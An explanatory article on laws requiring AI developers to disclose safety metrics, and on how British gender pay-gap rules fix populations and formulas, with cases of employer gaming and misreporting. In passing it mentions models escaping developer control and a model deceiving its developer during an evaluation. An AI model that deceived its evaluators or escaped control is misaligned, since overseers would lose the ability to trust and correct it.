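# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety metrics: who and what is counted, and how the figures are calculated

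## What a prescribed safety metric is, and what AI laws now require

Mandatory disclosure of AI safety metrics is a legal duty on AI developers to publish numbers that show how often, or how badly, their systems behave unsafely. California's disclosure law for the most powerful AI models has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect at the start of 2027, Illinois has approved one, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act. These laws require developers to publish a good deal about how they manage risk, but mostly let them decide which cases to test, what counts as a failure and what to divide the failures by. Those decisions can change a published figure severalfold even when the model's behavior stays the same.

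An *evaluation* is a structured test of an AI model or system under stated conditions. A developer might send a model a few hundred requests for help with a cyberattack and record how often it complies, or have it work on a simulated computer network and record whether it accesses parts it has no permission to use. Developers usually report the results in a *system card*, a document published with a new model that describes its evaluations and safeguards (filters and other protections). A *safety metric* is a number meant to show how often, or how badly, the system behaves unsafely.

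Most safety metrics are fractions. The *numerator* is the number of events counted, such as unsafe answers. The *denominator* is the number the developer divides by, such as the number of attempts, tasks, users or messages. An attempt here means one try at one test case. The developer draws its test cases from the *evaluation population*, the set of cases that the metric is meant to describe.

Suppose a developer tests a model 10 times on each of 100 tasks, and the model does something unsafe in 30 of the 1,000 attempts, spread across 20 tasks. The model failed in 3% of attempts, but it failed at least once on 20% of tasks. Both figures are correct failure rates, so a developer could report 3% and a critic 20% without disagreeing about what happened in the test.

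The 3% is the chance that a single run of a randomly chosen task fails, which is roughly what someone who asks once would want to know. The 20% is the share of tasks that failed at least once in ten runs, which matters more to anyone worried about a user who keeps trying until the model gives way. Neither figure can be worked out from the other. The same 3% of runs could come from three tasks that failed on all ten runs, which would make the task figure 3%, or from thirty tasks that failed once each, which would make it 30%. The 20% also depends on the choice of ten runs, because further runs of the same tasks could raise it but never lower it.

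The population of tasks matters just as much. If the developer adds 100 easy tasks, again with ten runs each, and the model never fails on them, the two rates drop to 1.5% and 10% even though the model has not changed.

A *prescribed metric* is one for which law or regulation, rather than the firm, sets the population, the denominator and the formula. British law does this for the pay gap between men and women, and New York City does it for some automated hiring tools. For the example above, the rule would have to specify which tasks belong in the test, how many times to run each, what counts as unsafe, which runs a developer may throw out, and whether to divide by attempts, divide by tasks, or publish both figures.

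### Three kinds of duty

A disclosure law can require much less than a prescribed metric. It can require a developer only to describe its practices, such as testing every model for cyber misuse before release and consulting outside experts, without publishing any figures. It can also require a developer to publish results but let it choose the test and how to calculate them. Under that duty, the developer in the example could publish 3%, or 20%, or perhaps a sentence calling the failure rate low. Only a duty to publish a prescribed metric would guarantee that two developers with the same test records publish the same figure.

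A requirement to publish "results" does not ensure comparable numbers, and most of what follows depends on this point.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) imposes both a duty to describe and a duty to report. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing used in training). It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

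A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, quotes the statute's requirement that the framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the measures taken in response, the use of outside assessors and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

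As Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer that departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Perversely, this gives developers some incentive to leave exact formulas for metrics out of their frameworks, because a framework that states only general intentions is much harder to breach.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify any redaction as far as those concerns permit,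 and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Those provisions don't specify how a developer should calculate a result, and the legislature knew this when it voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025), prepared for the bill's hearing on September 11, 2025, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and simply has developers explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Two months earlier, the committee had used almost the same words about the safety plans in an older draft, in its *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The statutory language that Kodama and Chen quote fits that reading, because it has the framework *describe* an *approach*.

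Between those two versions, the bill also lost provisions that would have helped an outsider check a figure. The July draft would have made developers describe how far external parties could reproduce their risk assessments. It would also have made them disclose how much access they gave outside assessors before release, and how they limited what those assessors could tell the public. The September list of duties covers only the extent of outside involvement. Reproducibility matters because a reader who can rerun or recount a test can convert 3% of attempts into 20% of tasks without anyone's permission.

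SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a flattering choice of denominator in an extreme case. But the final bill exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published the 3%, said plainly that it was a share of attempts, and never mentioned the 20% would have a strong defence.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The final version of the bill keeps these assessments confidential, although an earlier version would have made them public. Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death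 or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's public records law does not cover these reports. From January 2027 the office gives the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised and aggregated annual summary.

SB 53 comes closest to prescribing a count in its incident reporting rules, because the statute itself defines a critical safety incident. Under the July draft, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights was an incident, but under the September text it is one only if death or bodily injury results. A theft of weights that hurts nobody is therefore left out of the state's annual total. The definition also excludes a model's deception of its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke it. There may be good reasons for both exclusions, but a legislator reading the annual summary needs to know about them. The count also has no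 denominator, so five incidents among a million users would look the same as five among a billion.

The committee's July amendments would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Lawmakers dropped that requirement from the final bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The audits would have tested whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, but would not have prescribed a formula for calculating safety metrics.

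### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen consider it so similar to SB 53 that they discuss only two differences: developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their published frameworks must be more detailed. The more detailed frameworks could include more numbers. But requiring more detail does not by itself require developers to calculate those numbers the same way, since each could describe its own method at length.

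The states disagree most over outside evaluation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, reports that New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to use third-party evaluators. The requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed. California legislators added the same requirement to their bill in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text. Under both laws, outside evaluation is now optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it. Illinois SB 315 makes outside evaluation mandatory. A Michigan bill would do the same but is not close to passing, while a Massachusetts bill follows the New York and California model.

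CSIS otherwise groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws, as a law centred on a published safety framework. Compulsory outside evaluation does a lot to protect readers against false records. An outsider with proper access can confirm that the model really failed 30 times, that nobody deleted another 40 failures, and that the test ran under the conditions the developer claims. But unless somebody fixes the denominator, an honest evaluator could certify either the 3% or the 20%, so the developer can still choose the more flattering figure. A prescribed formula without any outside check has the reverse weakness, since a firm can apply it to bad records.

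### The European Union

According to Kodama and Chen, the EU AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models apply to any frontier company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of California's. A Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply, and its Safety and Security chapter covers signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act. Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

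The Code covers testing in more detail than any of the American laws do. Under the Code, evaluators should have documentation, staff, computing power and adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations, its written-out reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. CSIS notes that the Act itself does not require third-party evaluation. Signatories to the Code, however, commit to using independent external evaluators for new models, unless a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

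These rules set the conditions of a test. Testing a minimally guarded model for twenty days will probably reveal failures that two days with the finished product would miss. But Kodama and Chen's account of these standards includes no rule about which failures to count in a headline figure or what to divide them by. The same model will have different failure rates with its safeguards on and off, and a developer could meet all the conditions just listed and publish either rate.

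What reaches the public under the Code is chiefly the safety framework, which CSIS says developers may publish in redacted or summarised form. Serious incidents go to the AI Office, on deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Deadline for the first report | Type of incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | A serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious breach of cybersecurity, such as the theft of model weights |
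| 10 days | A death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to the environment or to property |

Here, a company must report the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt. EU and Californian counts of serious incidents would therefore differ even if the same company reported everything required to both regulators.

### The federal bill in the United States

There is no federal counterpart to any of this yet. In September 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported that no broad legal requirement obliges developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. A company that finds something alarming in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors or some other specific trigger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company for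 deceptive claims about its safeguards. That power applies to false claims, but the 3% figure is true.

Four senators introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act that month. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, named the sponsors as Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford, and said the FTC would enforce the act. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, their safeguards for children and adults, and their measures against misuse and dangerous operation. They would have to update these disclosures with each new model or substantial change, and the requirements would cover both open-source and closed models. Walter (2026), in *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*, adds that companies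 would also disclose risks.

On those accounts, the bill mainly requires descriptions. A description of a product's safeguards can be complete and accurate without any figure for how often they fail. The sponsors seem to want more from disclosure. In an earlier letter, which Senator Britt's office published, the same four senators argued that this sort of information lets outside evaluators assess a model's risks and helps organisations, governments and consumers make better-informed decisions. Consumers can use failure rates to choose between two models only if both companies calculated them the same way.

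### Where a formula could come from

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU Code, a set of voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine included a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A common way of calculating results was not among these shared measures, and it does not appear in the Californian and European duties that Kodama and Chen set out in January 2026. This is fairly good evidence that the laws themselves don't prescribe one. It is weaker evidence about the templates and technical standards that regulators and standards bodies issue under those laws, because a summary of the statute might not mention a formula they contain.

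In California such a formula would probably need new legislation, because no agency on the committee's September list of provisions has power to write a safety metric. Under the listed provisions, the Office of Emergency Services can designate certain federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of who is covered. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General issue regulations on those definitions, but the final bill dropped that power. A formula could still come in indirectly, through standards, since a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches incorporating national and international standards. If a standards body agreed on a formula, every large developer would have to say something about it, though not necessarily adopt it. A developer that did put it in its framework would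 then be bound by it.

Europe has a more direct route because the AI Act recognises compliance with a European harmonised standard as an alternative to the Code of Practice. A standard that contained a formula would therefore carry legal weight from the start. A company could decline to follow it, but would then have to sign the Code or demonstrate another adequate means of compliance.

There is a serious case for not hurrying to prescribe a formula, since one written in 2025 might well have locked in a test that the next generation of models passed easily. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a deliberate answer to the dilemma that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay leaves society exposed. The law therefore relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise,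 to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies verify their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be as it implements the law.

The same report says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Leaving out how the figures are calculated makes it harder to serve that purpose, because a regulator who receives 3% from one company and 20% from another can't tell whether the second model is more dangerous or its developer is more candid. The worry about entrenchment also applies more strongly to some parts of a prescription than to others. Test tasks become outdated as models improve, but the distinction between an attempt and a task remains valid, so a legislature could require developers to report both the per-attempt and per-task rates, and the number of runs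 behind them, without prescribing any particular test.

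## How British pay-gap law fixes the population and the formula

Since 2017, British law has prescribed how large employers calculate and publish the pay gap between men and women. *The Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations 2017* cover private and voluntary employers in England, Scotland and Wales, and a separate set covers most public bodies. The Regulations specify which employees to include, which payments to count, how to convert those payments into an hourly rate and which denominator to use. SB 53 and its counterparts leave the equivalent decisions to AI developers.

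### Who belongs in the calculation

An employer has to report if it has 250 or more employees on the "snapshot date", which is 31 March for most public authorities and 5 April for other employers. Only people employed on that date count, so a shop that hires hundreds of people for Christmas and lets them go in January leaves them out of its figures. A company with 250 employees on 5 April and 240 a day later still has to report.

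The threshold is based on the number of people employed, so two employees who share one job count as two, according to the government's statutory guidance *Preparing your data*. It applies to each legal entity separately. A guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin gives the example of a group of three companies with 200 employees each. None of the three has to report, although the group employs 600 people.

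Next, the employer lists its "relevant employees", which means more or less everyone who works for it on the snapshot date. The Regulations use the Equality Act's wide definition of employment, so the list includes apprentices and self-employed contractors who must do the work themselves. It also includes casual staff who worked no shifts that month. An employer may leave out a contractor whose data it doesn't have and couldn't reasonably obtain, but Lewis Silkin advises that the contractor still counts towards the 250-employee threshold.

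Partners don't count as relevant employees. A partner usually takes a share of the firm's profits instead of a wage, but *Preparing your data* tells employers to leave out salaried partners too. In a law firm, this can remove many of the best-paid people from the figures. The Law Society recommends that firms publish a second set of gaps with partners included.

Most of the figures cover only "full-pay relevant employees", meaning relevant employees who were not on reduced or no pay because of leave during the pay period that contains the snapshot date. This excludes someone on maternity leave at the statutory rate but not someone on holiday at full pay. Lewis Silkin gives the example of an employee whose maternity leave starts on 30 April at 90% of her normal pay. That one day of slightly lower pay excludes her from the hourly pay figures, though she still counts towards the 250-employee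 threshold and in the bonus figures.

An *exclusion rule*, which removes cases from a calculation, leaves out employees whose pay fell because they were on leave. It stops leave from looking like low pay, but doesn't do the same for strikes. *Preparing your data* gives the example of two employees who normally earn £400 for a five-day week. One takes a day of unpaid leave for a funeral, earns £320, and is excluded. The other goes on strike for two days, earns £240, and is counted because a strike isn't leave. If his contract is for 40 hours, his hourly rate comes out at £6 instead of £10, because the employer divides three days' pay by five days' hours.

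The pay figures use only full-pay relevant employees, while the bonus figures use all relevant employees. Employers often confuse the two groups, according to *Complying with gender pay gap reporting*, a guide from CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff. Another CIPD explainer, *Gender pay gap reporting*, itself refers to full-pay relevant employees when it discusses the share of people who receive a bonus, although the Regulations base that figure on all relevant employees.

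### From a payslip to an hourly rate

The Regulations distinguish ordinary pay from bonus pay. Ordinary pay covers basic pay, allowances, piecework, pay for leave and shift premiums. It excludes overtime, redundancy pay and anything other than money, so a car allowance counts but a company car does not. Bonus pay covers money, vouchers and securities that relate to profit sharing, productivity, performance, incentives or commission.

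The employer then works out each full-pay employee's hourly rate in six steps:

1. Identify all the ordinary pay and bonus pay that the employee received in the pay period containing the snapshot date.
2. Take out any ordinary pay that would normally fall in a different pay period, such as back pay.
3. Scale any bonus that covers a longer or shorter period, by dividing it by the number of days it covers and multiplying by the number of days in the pay period.
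4. Add the amounts together.
5. Multiply the total by 7 and divide by the number of days in the pay period, to get weekly pay. A month counts as 30.44 days.
6. Divide by the employee's weekly working hours.

In the guidance's example, Aida receives £1,000 in ordinary pay and £300 in bonus pay over 14 days, or £650 a week. She works 40 hours a week, so her hourly rate is £16.25.

Even with steps this exact, the timing of a payment can change the result. Suppose two people each earn £3,000 a month for a 40-hour week, plus a bonus of £12,000 a year, which one receives in April and the other in December. Under step 3, the April bonus counts as about £1,000 for the month, so the first person's hourly rate is about £23. The second person's rate is about £17.25, because the December bonus falls outside the pay period and is left out. Two employers could follow all six steps correctly and still publish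 different pay gaps because they pay bonuses at different times of year.

Step 6 causes more trouble. The employer uses contracted hours for people with regular hours and a twelve-week average for people whose hours vary, skipping any week in which the employee did no work. *Preparing your data* shows how the average can produce a misleading figure, using the example of Kathy, who earns a basic £7.50 an hour plus small extras. She has averaged 40 hours a week, but in the week that contains the snapshot date she worked only 25 and was paid £217.50. The standard calculation divides £217.50 by 40 and gives her £5.44 an hour, which is less than her basic rate. The guidance tells her employer to divide by 25 instead, which gives £8.70.

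The Regulations allow an alternative to the twelve-week average when an employer is "not reasonably able to make the calculation". Kathy's employer can make the calculation, but the result makes no sense. The guidance therefore applies the exception more broadly than its wording allows, though for a good reason, and Lewis Silkin recommends the same approach for people on zero-hours contracts. The formula fails because the numerator comes from one week and the denominator from twelve. An AI rule that divided one month's incidents by a yearly average of monthly users would have a similar problem.

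### The formula

Once every full-pay employee has an hourly rate, the formula is short:

(A − B) / A × 100

For the mean gap, A is the mean hourly pay of the men and B is the mean hourly pay of the women. For the median gap, A and B are the men's and women's medians, each being the hourly pay of the person in the middle when everyone of that sex is ranked by pay. The result is positive when women earn less than men and negative when they earn more.

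The formula divides the pay difference by men's pay, which affects the size of the result. If men average £30 an hour and women £20, the gap is 33.3%. Dividing the same £10 by women's pay would give 50%. If women averaged £30 and men £20, the prescribed formula would give −50%, so a £10 difference looks larger when it favours women. This does little harm when every employer uses the same denominator, but it would matter much more if each could choose its own.

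A firm with ten full-pay employees can illustrate the calculation, though it would be far too small to have to report. The five men earn £12, £15, £20, £30 and £73 an hour, and the five women earn £12, £14, £18, £22 and £34. The men's mean is £30 and the women's is £20, so the mean gap is 33.3%. The medians are £20 and £18, so the median gap is 10%.

The mean gap is much larger because the man on £73 raises the men's mean but barely affects their median. CIPD explains that the rules require both figures because the median is a guide to what most people earn, while the mean shows the effect of people at the extremes.

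If the firm then makes that man a partner, he is no longer a relevant employee, even though his work and pay are unchanged. The remaining four men have a mean of £19.25 and a median of £17.50, so the firm would report a mean gap of −3.9% and a median gap of −2.9%, meaning that its women earn slightly more than its men.

Excluding employees whose pay is reduced because they are on leave can move the figures in the opposite direction. If the man on £73 is still an employee but the woman on £34 is on reduced maternity pay in April, her exclusion lowers the women's mean to £16.50 and their median to £16.

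| Who is in the calculation | Mean gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| All ten people | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Everyone except the man on £73 | −3.9% | −2.9% |
| Everyone except the woman on £34 | 45.0% | 20.0% |

The formula and each person's hourly pay are the same in every row, and only the people counted differ. If the Regulations fixed only the formula, an employer could choose among these rows. Because they also fix the population, the firm can't just leave out its best-paid man. To exclude him, it would have to make him a partner, since partners aren't counted.

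People also disagree about how to express the gap. The government's guidance *Making your calculations* translates each percentage into pence, so the 33.3% above means that a woman earns 67p for every £1 a man earns. A randomised trial for the British government compared five ways of presenting the gap, and readers understood it best in money terms, according to the OECD's *The nature of pay gap reporting*. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS's 10 Proposed Reforms for Gender Pay Gap Reporting* proposes dropping the percentages.

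### Bonuses and companion figures

The bonus gap uses the same formula on a different population and period. It covers every bonus that relevant employees received in the twelve months up to the snapshot date, and employers do not adjust for working hours. A part-timer who works half the hours and gets half the bonus therefore adds to the gap. Bonuses count when they are received, regardless of the year they were for. If a company pays one year's bonuses late, in May, and the next year's on time, in March, both count in the same twelve months.

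The bonus gap excludes people who received no bonus. The Regulations define A as the mean bonus of the men who received one, and B as the mean bonus of the women who received one.

Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women, and gives a £1,000 bonus to 50 of the men and 10 of the women. The mean bonus is £1,000 for both the men and the women who received one, so the bonus gap is 0%. Averaged over all employees, however, the bonus is £500 per man and £100 per woman, a gap of 80%.

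The 0% is correct but badly misleading on its own. The Regulations therefore also require the company to publish the percentage of men and the percentage of women who received a bonus. Here those are 50% and 10%, so a reader can see that women were much less likely to receive one. A *companion figure* is a second prescribed figure that reveals what the first one hides.

A good companion figure lets the reader do more than notice a problem. Here it is enough to recover the missing number. The average bonus per employee is the average bonus per recipient multiplied by the share of employees who received one, so the gap per employee is

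1 − (1 − bonus gap) × (women's share ÷ men's share)

with the gaps and shares written as decimals. For the company above, that is 1 − 1 × (0.10 ÷ 0.50), or 80%.

At Acme Ltd, the imaginary company in *Making your calculations*, men who got a bonus averaged £1,650 and women who got one averaged £1,490, a bonus gap of 9.7%. But 94.5% of the men got a bonus, compared with only 64% of the women. The same sum gives a gap of about 39% when the averages include employees who got no bonus.

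This works only for the mean, because a median can't be calculated from a share and another median. The median bonus gap can also change sharply from year to year when bonuses come in fixed amounts. The UK Statistics Authority's *Gender pay gap report* explains that its own median is always one of those amounts, which could be £50 for one group and £250 for another. That 80% gap could disappear the next year if a different person were in the middle of one group.

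The employer also ranks all its full-pay employees by hourly rate, divides the list into quarters and publishes the percentage of men and women in each. If 36 women and 4 men earn the same rate and the line between two quarters falls among them, the Regulations require the employer to split them so that the proportion of women in the tied group is the same on each side. This stops the employer from putting all four men on whichever side looks better. Each employer publishes 14 numbers in total, made up of these eight percentages, the two bonus shares and the four gaps.

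The quarters can show that an employer's women are mostly in its low-paid jobs, but they wouldn't reveal that a partner has been left out. In the ten-person firm, the top quarter is the man on £73 and the woman on £34. After he becomes a partner and is no longer counted, it is the woman on £34 and the man on £30, so it is half women in both cases. To reveal the omission, employers would have to publish how many people they left out and why, which the Regulations don't require. The same problem arises in AI testing whenever a developer discards some of its test attempts before calculating a failure rate.

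### Signing, publishing and reviewing

The employer must publish its figures within twelve months of the snapshot date. A director, or the equivalent in other kinds of organisation, must sign a statement that the information is accurate. The employer must keep the figures and the statement on its own website for at least three years. It must also publish the figures, with the signatory's name and job title, on a government website where anyone can look up different employers. The signature makes a named person accountable for the figures, but it does not replace checking them.

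The Regulations also require the government to review them at least every five years and to ask whether lighter rules could meet the same objectives. The first review was due by April 2022. The Government Equalities Office's *Post-implementation review of the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2023) was published about a year late and recommended keeping the Regulations unchanged. It estimated the annual cost at under £500 per company, based on assumptions made before the rules began about how long the work would take. Employers already have most of the pay data in their payroll, so an AI safety test would presumably cost far more.

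The review also cites two studies of the rules' effects. Both used official earnings data, instead of employers' own published figures, to compare employers just above the 250-employee threshold with those just below it. They found that by 2019 the rules had narrowed the pay gap at the larger employers by 14% and 19% respectively, chiefly because men's pay grew more slowly. According to the review, this may not hold for companies much bigger than 300 or 350 people. The sharp threshold made the rules easier to evaluate than a rule covering every employer would have been, because it gave the researchers a comparison group.

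Not every year's figures are comparable, even though the formula stayed the same. During the pandemic the government issued new guidance on how to treat furloughed employees, so the Government Equalities Office advises caution in comparing 2020–21 with 2017–18. An employer's gap could change between those years partly because the calculation included different people.

The next change will leave the formulas as they are. Large employers will have to publish plans for reducing their gaps as well as the figures, and government guidance suggests a first compulsory deadline of April 4, 2028, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Launches Guidance On Pay Gap And Menopause Action Plans* (2026). The detailed regulations had not been published when that article was written.

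### What other countries count

Other countries' rules differ on nearly all of these points. The OECD compared the rules for private employers in 21 of its member countries in 2022. Eight required employers to publish the gap itself, and another eight required average pay for men and women separately. The rest either didn't specify the statistic or collected every employee's salary. Only Britain and Korea required company-wide pay figures alone, while 16 countries required a breakdown by type of job.

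A breakdown by job can make a large gap disappear. Imagine a company with ten managers, eight men and two women, who each earn £40 an hour, and ten other staff, two men and eight women, who each earn £15. Men average £35 and women £20, so Britain's formula gives a gap of 42.9%. A country that asked only for the gap within each type of job would get 0% for managers and 0% for other staff. The overall gap shows that men have most of the well-paid jobs, and the gaps by job show that men and women in the same job earn the same. The OECD recommends publishing both, along with the number of men and women in each type of job.

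The employers covered differ as well. Frey, in *Company pay gap reporting*, an earlier OECD chapter with data from 2021, found thresholds that ranged from 10 employees in Sweden to 518 in Israel. Combining her account with the later comparison gives a sense of the variety:

| Country | Private employers covered | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 or more employees | Mean and median gaps in hourly pay and in bonuses |
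| Korea | 500 or more (300 or more in some business groups) | Gap in mean yearly pay, including bonuses |
| Austria | 150 or more | Mean or median pay of men and women, by job group |
| Lithuania | More than 20 | Mean pay of men and women, including bonuses, by job group |

An average of all published gaps in Britain therefore describes large employers, while the same average in Lithuania would also include many small ones. The two averages could differ even if every company in both countries behaved identically.

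The choice between hourly and yearly pay matters just as much. If the women in a company work half as many hours as the men at the same hourly rate, the British gap is zero. A gap in yearly pay would be 50% unless the rule adjusted for hours. Japan uses yearly pay and tells employers to publish women's pay as a percentage of men's. A company with a British-style gap of 33.3% in yearly pay would publish 66.7% in Japan, where a higher figure, unlike in Britain, means women are paid more relative to men. Japanese employers may also choose whether to count severance pay and commuting allowances.

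Ireland uses the same formula as Britain and adds separate gaps for part-time and temporary staff. Some differences between countries' rules are easy to undo. Readers can turn a Japanese ratio into a British-style gap by subtracting it from 100%, and if a country publishes men's and women's averages separately, they can calculate the ratio or the gap. But readers who have only the published averages can't add back employees the rules left out, or convert yearly pay to hourly pay without knowing the hours worked.

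## How employers game, misreport and supplement their pay-gap figures

Employers can make a pay gap look better by benefiting from a lawful exclusion, filing a wrong number, or publishing their own figures and explanations beside the required ones. These practices need different remedies, though people often lump them together as gaming. Closing a lawful exclusion means changing the rule, and catching a wrong number means checking the filings. A supplementary figure may need no remedy if readers can see how it relates to the required one.

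### Law firms without their partners

As the first filing deadline approached in 2018, London's 25 largest law firms reported an average pay gap of 20%, while most banks reported more than 40%, according to Bloomberg's *Hidden Gender?*. The law firms' figures were lower mainly because the Regulations leave out partners, who are a firm's best-paid people. Women rarely made up more than a fifth of a partnership. A bank's best-paid people are employees, so its figures include them.

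Politicians objected loudly. Nicky Morgan, who chaired Parliament's Treasury Committee, said in a statement carried by Insurance Journal that the firms appeared to be abiding by "the letter of the law, but not the spirit". Labour's equalities spokeswoman, Dawn Butler, wanted sanctions for firms that didn't resubmit. Some firms then published figures that included their partners:

| | Mean gap without partners | Mean gap with partners |
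|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 18% | 43% |
| EY | 20% | 38% |
| Clifford Chance | Less than 22% | 66% |
| Largest 25 law firms, average | 20% | About 60%, among those that published one |

Including partners raised the law firms' pay gap from half that of the banks to well above it. When Bloomberg counted, only nine of the 25 firms had included partners in some form, so the 60% figure covers only firms that chose to do so. The gaps at the other sixteen might be smaller or larger.

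The original figures are hard to call cheating, because the firms calculated what the law told them to. The government's data left out partners for every firm, so the larger figures could only be supplementary. A firm that promoted a well-paid man to partner to remove him from its figures would be gaming the rule in a stronger sense, but neither news report describes a firm doing that.

Excluding partners still distorts comparisons. A law firm set up as an ordinary company has to count its senior lawyers because they are employees, so it will probably report a wider gap than a partnership that pays similar people similar amounts. The supplementary figures did not fully solve the problem, because there was no rule for converting a partner's share of the year's profit into an hourly rate. Bloomberg also noted that firms are hard to compare because some have only equity partners, while others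 have salaried partners who take some of the profit.

Employers could also avoid the rule by staying below 250 employees, but there is little sign that they do. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) looked for a cluster of employers just under the threshold in each year after the government announced it, and found no statistically significant jump. That isn't surprising, because the calculation is fairly cheap and turning away staff to avoid it would be expensive.

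Companies may be more tempted to restructure when the disclosure concerns harm. Cascino and Correia (2025), in *Behind the Corporate Veil*, studied rules in many countries that require companies to disclose environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. After a country adopted such a rule, harmful incidents became rarer at parent companies based there but more frequent at their subsidiaries, relative to subsidiaries in the same country whose parents faced no such rule. The increase was especially large at subsidiaries in countries with a weaker rule of law.

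Incidents across the whole group still fell, so the rules seem to have done some good. But part of the parent's improvement came from moving the harm elsewhere, even though the rules typically covered the whole group. An AI rule that counted incidents only at the company that trains a model could lead companies to do the same.

### Wrong numbers

In late 2017 the fashion company Hugo Boss, which employed 900 people in Britain, reported that it had no pay gap of any kind, that every quarter of its pay range was 53% men and 47% women, and that everyone received a bonus. The *Financial Times* pointed out that this was unusual. The company then refiled, correcting its mean gap to 33% and its median gap to 77%, as Moss (2017) recounts in *Some gender pay gap reporting "statistically improbable"*. Only 322 employers had filed by then, and 16 of them had reported zero for both the mean and the median.

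In *Misreporting of Mandatory ESG Disclosures*, Bailey, Glaeser and colleagues checked the filings for 2017 to 2020 with a test that needs only the filings themselves. It works because the pay quarters show roughly where the median woman and the median man rank by pay.

One of their examples is an employer whose quarters, from lowest paid to highest, are 20%, 25%, 30% and 20% women. Suppose it has 400 full-pay employees, 100 in each quarter. Of its 95 women, 45 are in the bottom half, so the median woman (the 48th from the bottom) is in the upper middle quarter. Of its 305 men, 155 are in the bottom half, so the median man (the 153rd) is in the lower middle quarter. The median woman must therefore earn at least as much as the median man. If the employer also reports a positive median gap, at least one of its figures is wrong.

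About 4.8% of filings failed this test. The annual rate ranged from 4.3% to 5.1% and was higher in 2018 and 2020 than in 2017, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the failures.

The statistician Nigel Marriott (2018), in *The three most common mistakes made in gender pay gap reports*, ran a similar check on the first year's figures and found definite errors at 9% of employers. Most of the difference between the two results comes from how the checks treat a median gap of exactly zero. Marriott counted 563 employers as definitely wrong because they reported a zero median gap although men and women were spread quite differently across the pay quarters. Without those employers, the number with definite errors drops to 363 out of 10,504, or 3.5%.

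Bailey and colleagues accept that a reported median gap of zero can be true, because the median man and the median woman can both belong to a large group on the same hourly rate. But the group sometimes has to be very large. In one of their illustrations, a firm with 260 employees would need at least 100 on identical pay for its zero to be true. A supermarket might well have that many people on one rate, but an engineering firm probably wouldn't.

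Consistency tests can miss invented figures, because someone who invents a whole set will usually make them agree. Hugo Boss's original filing would have passed, since a zero median gap is consistent with having the same proportion of women in every pay quarter.

To look for that kind of error, Bailey and colleagues examined how often employers reported a mean gap of exactly 0.0%. Every employee's pay affects the mean, so even an employer with very equal pay should narrowly miss zero in most years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of employers reporting each whole percentage from −10 to 10, and measured how far the number at zero rose above the curve.

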